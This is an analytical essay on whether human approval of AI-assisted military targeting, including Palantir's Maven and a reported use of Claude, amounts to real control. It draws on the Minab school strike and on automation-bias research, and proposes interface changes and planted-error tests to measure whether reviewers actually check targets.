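The military could gather similar evidence without letting software choose targets. It could run the selection software in the background on drones flown by people and record which vehicles the software would have attacked. Each flight would test the software against a real enemy in real weather, and its choices could be compared with the pilot's. Ukrainian and Russian drones have already recorded a great deal of combat video, so researchers with access to it could start before the United States fields anything new.

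## Does human approval of a machine's target amount to control?

Testing can show how often software picks the wrong target, but somebody still has to catch the remaining mistakes. Both US standards give that job to a person, usually an operator or commander for a conventional strike and always the president for a nuclear one. Critics doubt that this is much of a safeguard when software has already found, identified and ranked the target and the person has a minute or two to agree.

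Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for AI in targeting, on the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Pentagon answers that commanders make every decision and are responsible for it. Both descriptions can fit the same approval, so the dispute is about what the person knew and checked before giving it.

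### From a video feed to an order

The Pentagon's most important decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, one analyst in 2022 would have needed 85 years to review a single day's images from the satellites of one commercial company, Maxar.

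Maven puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes on the user's screen, and an analyst confirms or corrects each label. When the user picks a target, another program ranks the aircraft, ships or batteries that could hit it, using distance, fuel and time to strike. The request then goes up the chain of command on the same system, an officer approves it, and a unit fires.

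In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks, where Maven runs. Analysts can ask a language model questions in ordinary English, have it summarise documents, or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. One unnamed official estimated to the journalist Katrina Manson that such models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

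The saving in staff is better documented. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders then hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all 20 people worked at once and each decision took only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

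Directive 3000.09 covers little of this because the Department of Defense wrote it for weapon systems, and Maven is not one. A Tomahawk cruise missile that flies to coordinates somebody entered does not need senior review, however the operator selected the target. Testers must show that the missile hits its coordinates, but the directive does not require them to test whether people and software choose the right ones. Neither the wider definition that Bondar and Mande of CSIS want nor the House bill's rules for planning software had taken effect by early December.

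### A thousand targets in a day

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven but does not give the earlier figure. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

How much of this work Claude did is uncertain. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian added that Palantir's software recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess a strike's legal grounds. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents, and says that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) says that, in early March, the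 reports of Claude's role rested on two unnamed sources and the Pentagon had not explained how it was using the model.

The accounts may describe different parts of one system. The legal assessment is the most important detail to confirm, because military lawyers are supposed to check a target independently of the people who proposed it. If they start from the software's legal reasoning, their check is less independent than it appears.

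A thousand approvals in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Over the first 38 days the average was about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. These are rates for the whole force, and many people can review targets at once, so the time for each target depends on the number of reviewers. The table assumes a rota of people who each work 12 hours a day without a break. The staff numbers are also assumptions, because the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran. The 20 and 2,000 are the sizes of the two targeting cells.

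| Reviewers on the rota (assumed) | One check per target | Three separate checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 8 hours |

The real times would be shorter, since reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. Still, the table shows that the 86-second figure doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a target. A military that strikes 1,000 targets a day can have someone spend an hour on each one if it employs enough people, but Maven's main selling point is that it needs far fewer.

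Supporters reasonably reply that a faster review need not involve much less analysis. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, an analyst who took ten hours over a target spent only 18 minutes analysing it, so 14 minutes spent entirely on analysis would be nearly as good. But collecting the data also meant opening the original pictures, which is how an analyst would notice that one was out of date, perhaps by ten years.

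People also don't necessarily use the time they have. In 2024 an Israeli officer told the magazine +972 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

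### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound.

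The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, the only official body to have published findings, reported on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that US forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission concluded that the United States acted without adequately verifying intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. The investigators judged this reckless rather than negligent. They also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Reuters does not report any finding about AI.

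The Pentagon has published nothing comparable. In March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, people familiar with the matter said that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by early December. The House and Senate defence bills both contain provisions meant to force the report's release, and the House version would have it sent to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion.

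Everything else comes from press reports, which mostly cite unnamed officials. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the New York Times reported in March that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of human error. Albergotti reached the same view a week later, after talking to former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said that the compound would have been on a list analysts had built over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

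In September, Bloomberg's sources, who were directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation, attributed a larger role to software. They said the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

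These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In all of them, the original mistake was people's failure to correct a record. Satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch in 2018. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the reliance on AI came afterwards, when people took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked. No source establishes that AI caused the strike, or that the school would have survived without Maven.

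Lack of time doesn't fully explain it either. If 20 reviewers had worked 12-hour shifts over the last two days, they could have given each of 1,000 targets nearly half an hour. Comparing an old picture of the site with a recent one takes much less time than that, but somebody has to think to do it.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site, though such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error. But misidentification is common enough to justify employing people to look for it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that traced half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification.

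Better software might also have caught the mistake. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and targeting experts have suggested automatic checks against public maps, NDTV reports. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already found some. The feature is probably worth having, but it also gives reviewers a much better reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe.

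### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion even when the person's job is to check it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Minab, as Bloomberg's sources describe it, involved an error of omission.

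Crootof, a law professor, counts automation bias among the main causes of the Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner, because the ship's Aegis system had marked the aircraft with a fighter icon. The crew also misreported the altitude, which Aegis had recorded correctly, so they seem to have trusted the icon because it matched the attack they feared and overlooked the altitude data that did not. A reviewer who expects a military target may therefore be especially ready to accept a label that confirms it.

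In the classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

Michael Horowitz, who updated Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This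 is fairly hopeful for a military that trains its staff well, although the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

A newer study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), was less encouraging. Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images of civilians and enemy fighters and asked whether to fire on each. A robot then gave a recommendation, which the researchers had set at random. Although participants had been told that the robot could make mistakes, they changed their minds in most cases when the recommendation contradicted their choice, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

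Experts are better at catching a machine's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Unlike most people in such experiments, the radiologists were doing a task they did for a living. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of targeting staff.

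The radiology result also suggests that human review may get worse as software improves. A reviewer who has to correct two labels in five, as Maven's 60% accuracy in 2024 implied, stays alert. When the software is right 99 times in 100, the reviewer sees a long run of correct answers before each mistake and comes to think that checking is a waste of time.

### What makes people check

Training has had mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong automated advice, but no less likely to miss problems the automation failed to flag. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed patients with help from a language model. Those given some deliberately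 wrong advice scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those given sound advice.

Changing the interface looks more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, compared ways of showing AI advice to 199 people. Some saw the advice with an explanation. Others had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These delays and extra steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem in an organisation that judges software by speed.

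A targeting system could show a reviewer the newest image of a building without a label and have them write down what it appears to be. The system would then show that the database lists the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Someone looking at painted walls and a football pitch would probably have written "school". The extra step might take two minutes, which is feasible at 14 minutes per target but not at 72 seconds.

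The finding about crews matters because the kill chain relies on many people, including analysts, lawyers and commanders, to review a target. If three reviewers all read the same database entry, a mistake in it that the first misses will very likely get past the others too, so three reviews may catch few more errors than one. If each instead caught half of the errors independently, only one in eight would get past all three.

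### The president's few minutes

A president responding to a missile warning has perhaps ten minutes, about seven times the Iran war's 86-second average, to make a decision that could kill millions. Everything the president knows has passed through other people and their software. A president can't check a radar track, so in practice warning officers do the checking earlier. For this problem, a rule about "informing" the decision therefore matters more than one about "executing" it.

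Those officers habitually compare satellite and radar reports, a safeguard that Central Command's reviewers apparently lacked. If the officers read only a fused assessment, they will rely on a single source, just as the three reviewers relied on one database. An officer may then tell the president that confidence is high when that confidence comes entirely from the program. The president, hearing this from a person, will reasonably assume that a human formed the judgment.

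The remedy from the interface experiments would suit this job quite well. Officers could record their own reading of the satellite data and of the radar data before the screen showed the software's conclusion, and the president could hear whether the two agreed. This would use up some seconds of a very short timetable, but it would preserve the chance that a person notices something odd, such as an attack that makes no political sense.

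A president is also under far more pressure to accept a machine's warning of nuclear attack than an officer is to accept a machine's target. An officer who wrongly rejects a target loses one strike and can usually try again, but a president who wrongly disbelieves a warning may lose hundreds of land-based missiles. Submarines that can retaliate later reduce the pressure on the president.

### Responsibility, and the records that would test it

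In reply to critics, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". According to NDTV, the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, also makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever automated tool they use, and warns that automation does not replace human thinking. In June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

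A commander can be responsible for a strike without controlling it if they had no realistic chance of judging it, so supporters of meaningful human control require adequate information as well as a named person. But the Pentagon's reply has some experimental support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability has this effect only if people expect it. Nine months after Minab, the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, so officers approving targets today may not expect to be held accountable.

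The Pentagon could measure whether human review is real. The most obvious statistic is the share of proposed targets that people reject, but it can hide large differences between reviewers. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 40 of the mistakes approves 96% of the list, while a careless one who catches ten approves 99% and lets through 40 wrongful strikes instead of ten.

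Planting mistakes would distinguish the two reviewers. Airport security services already do this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and counting how many the screeners find. In exercises, the Pentagon could add 50 targets that its experts know to be wrong, including some with outdated records and no warning flag, and publish the share that reviewers caught. It could run the test at 100 targets a day and again at 1,000 to show how much speed affects that share.

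The useful records for real strikes are about the reviewer, including how long each person had the file open, which images they viewed, how old those images were, and why they rejected any targets. Maven already carries requests from analyst to commander, so the software may well keep much of this. The Senate committee wants records of a system's data and logic, but those would not show whether anybody had read them. For the Minab strike, the log could show whether anyone opened an image taken after 2017 before the missiles were launched.
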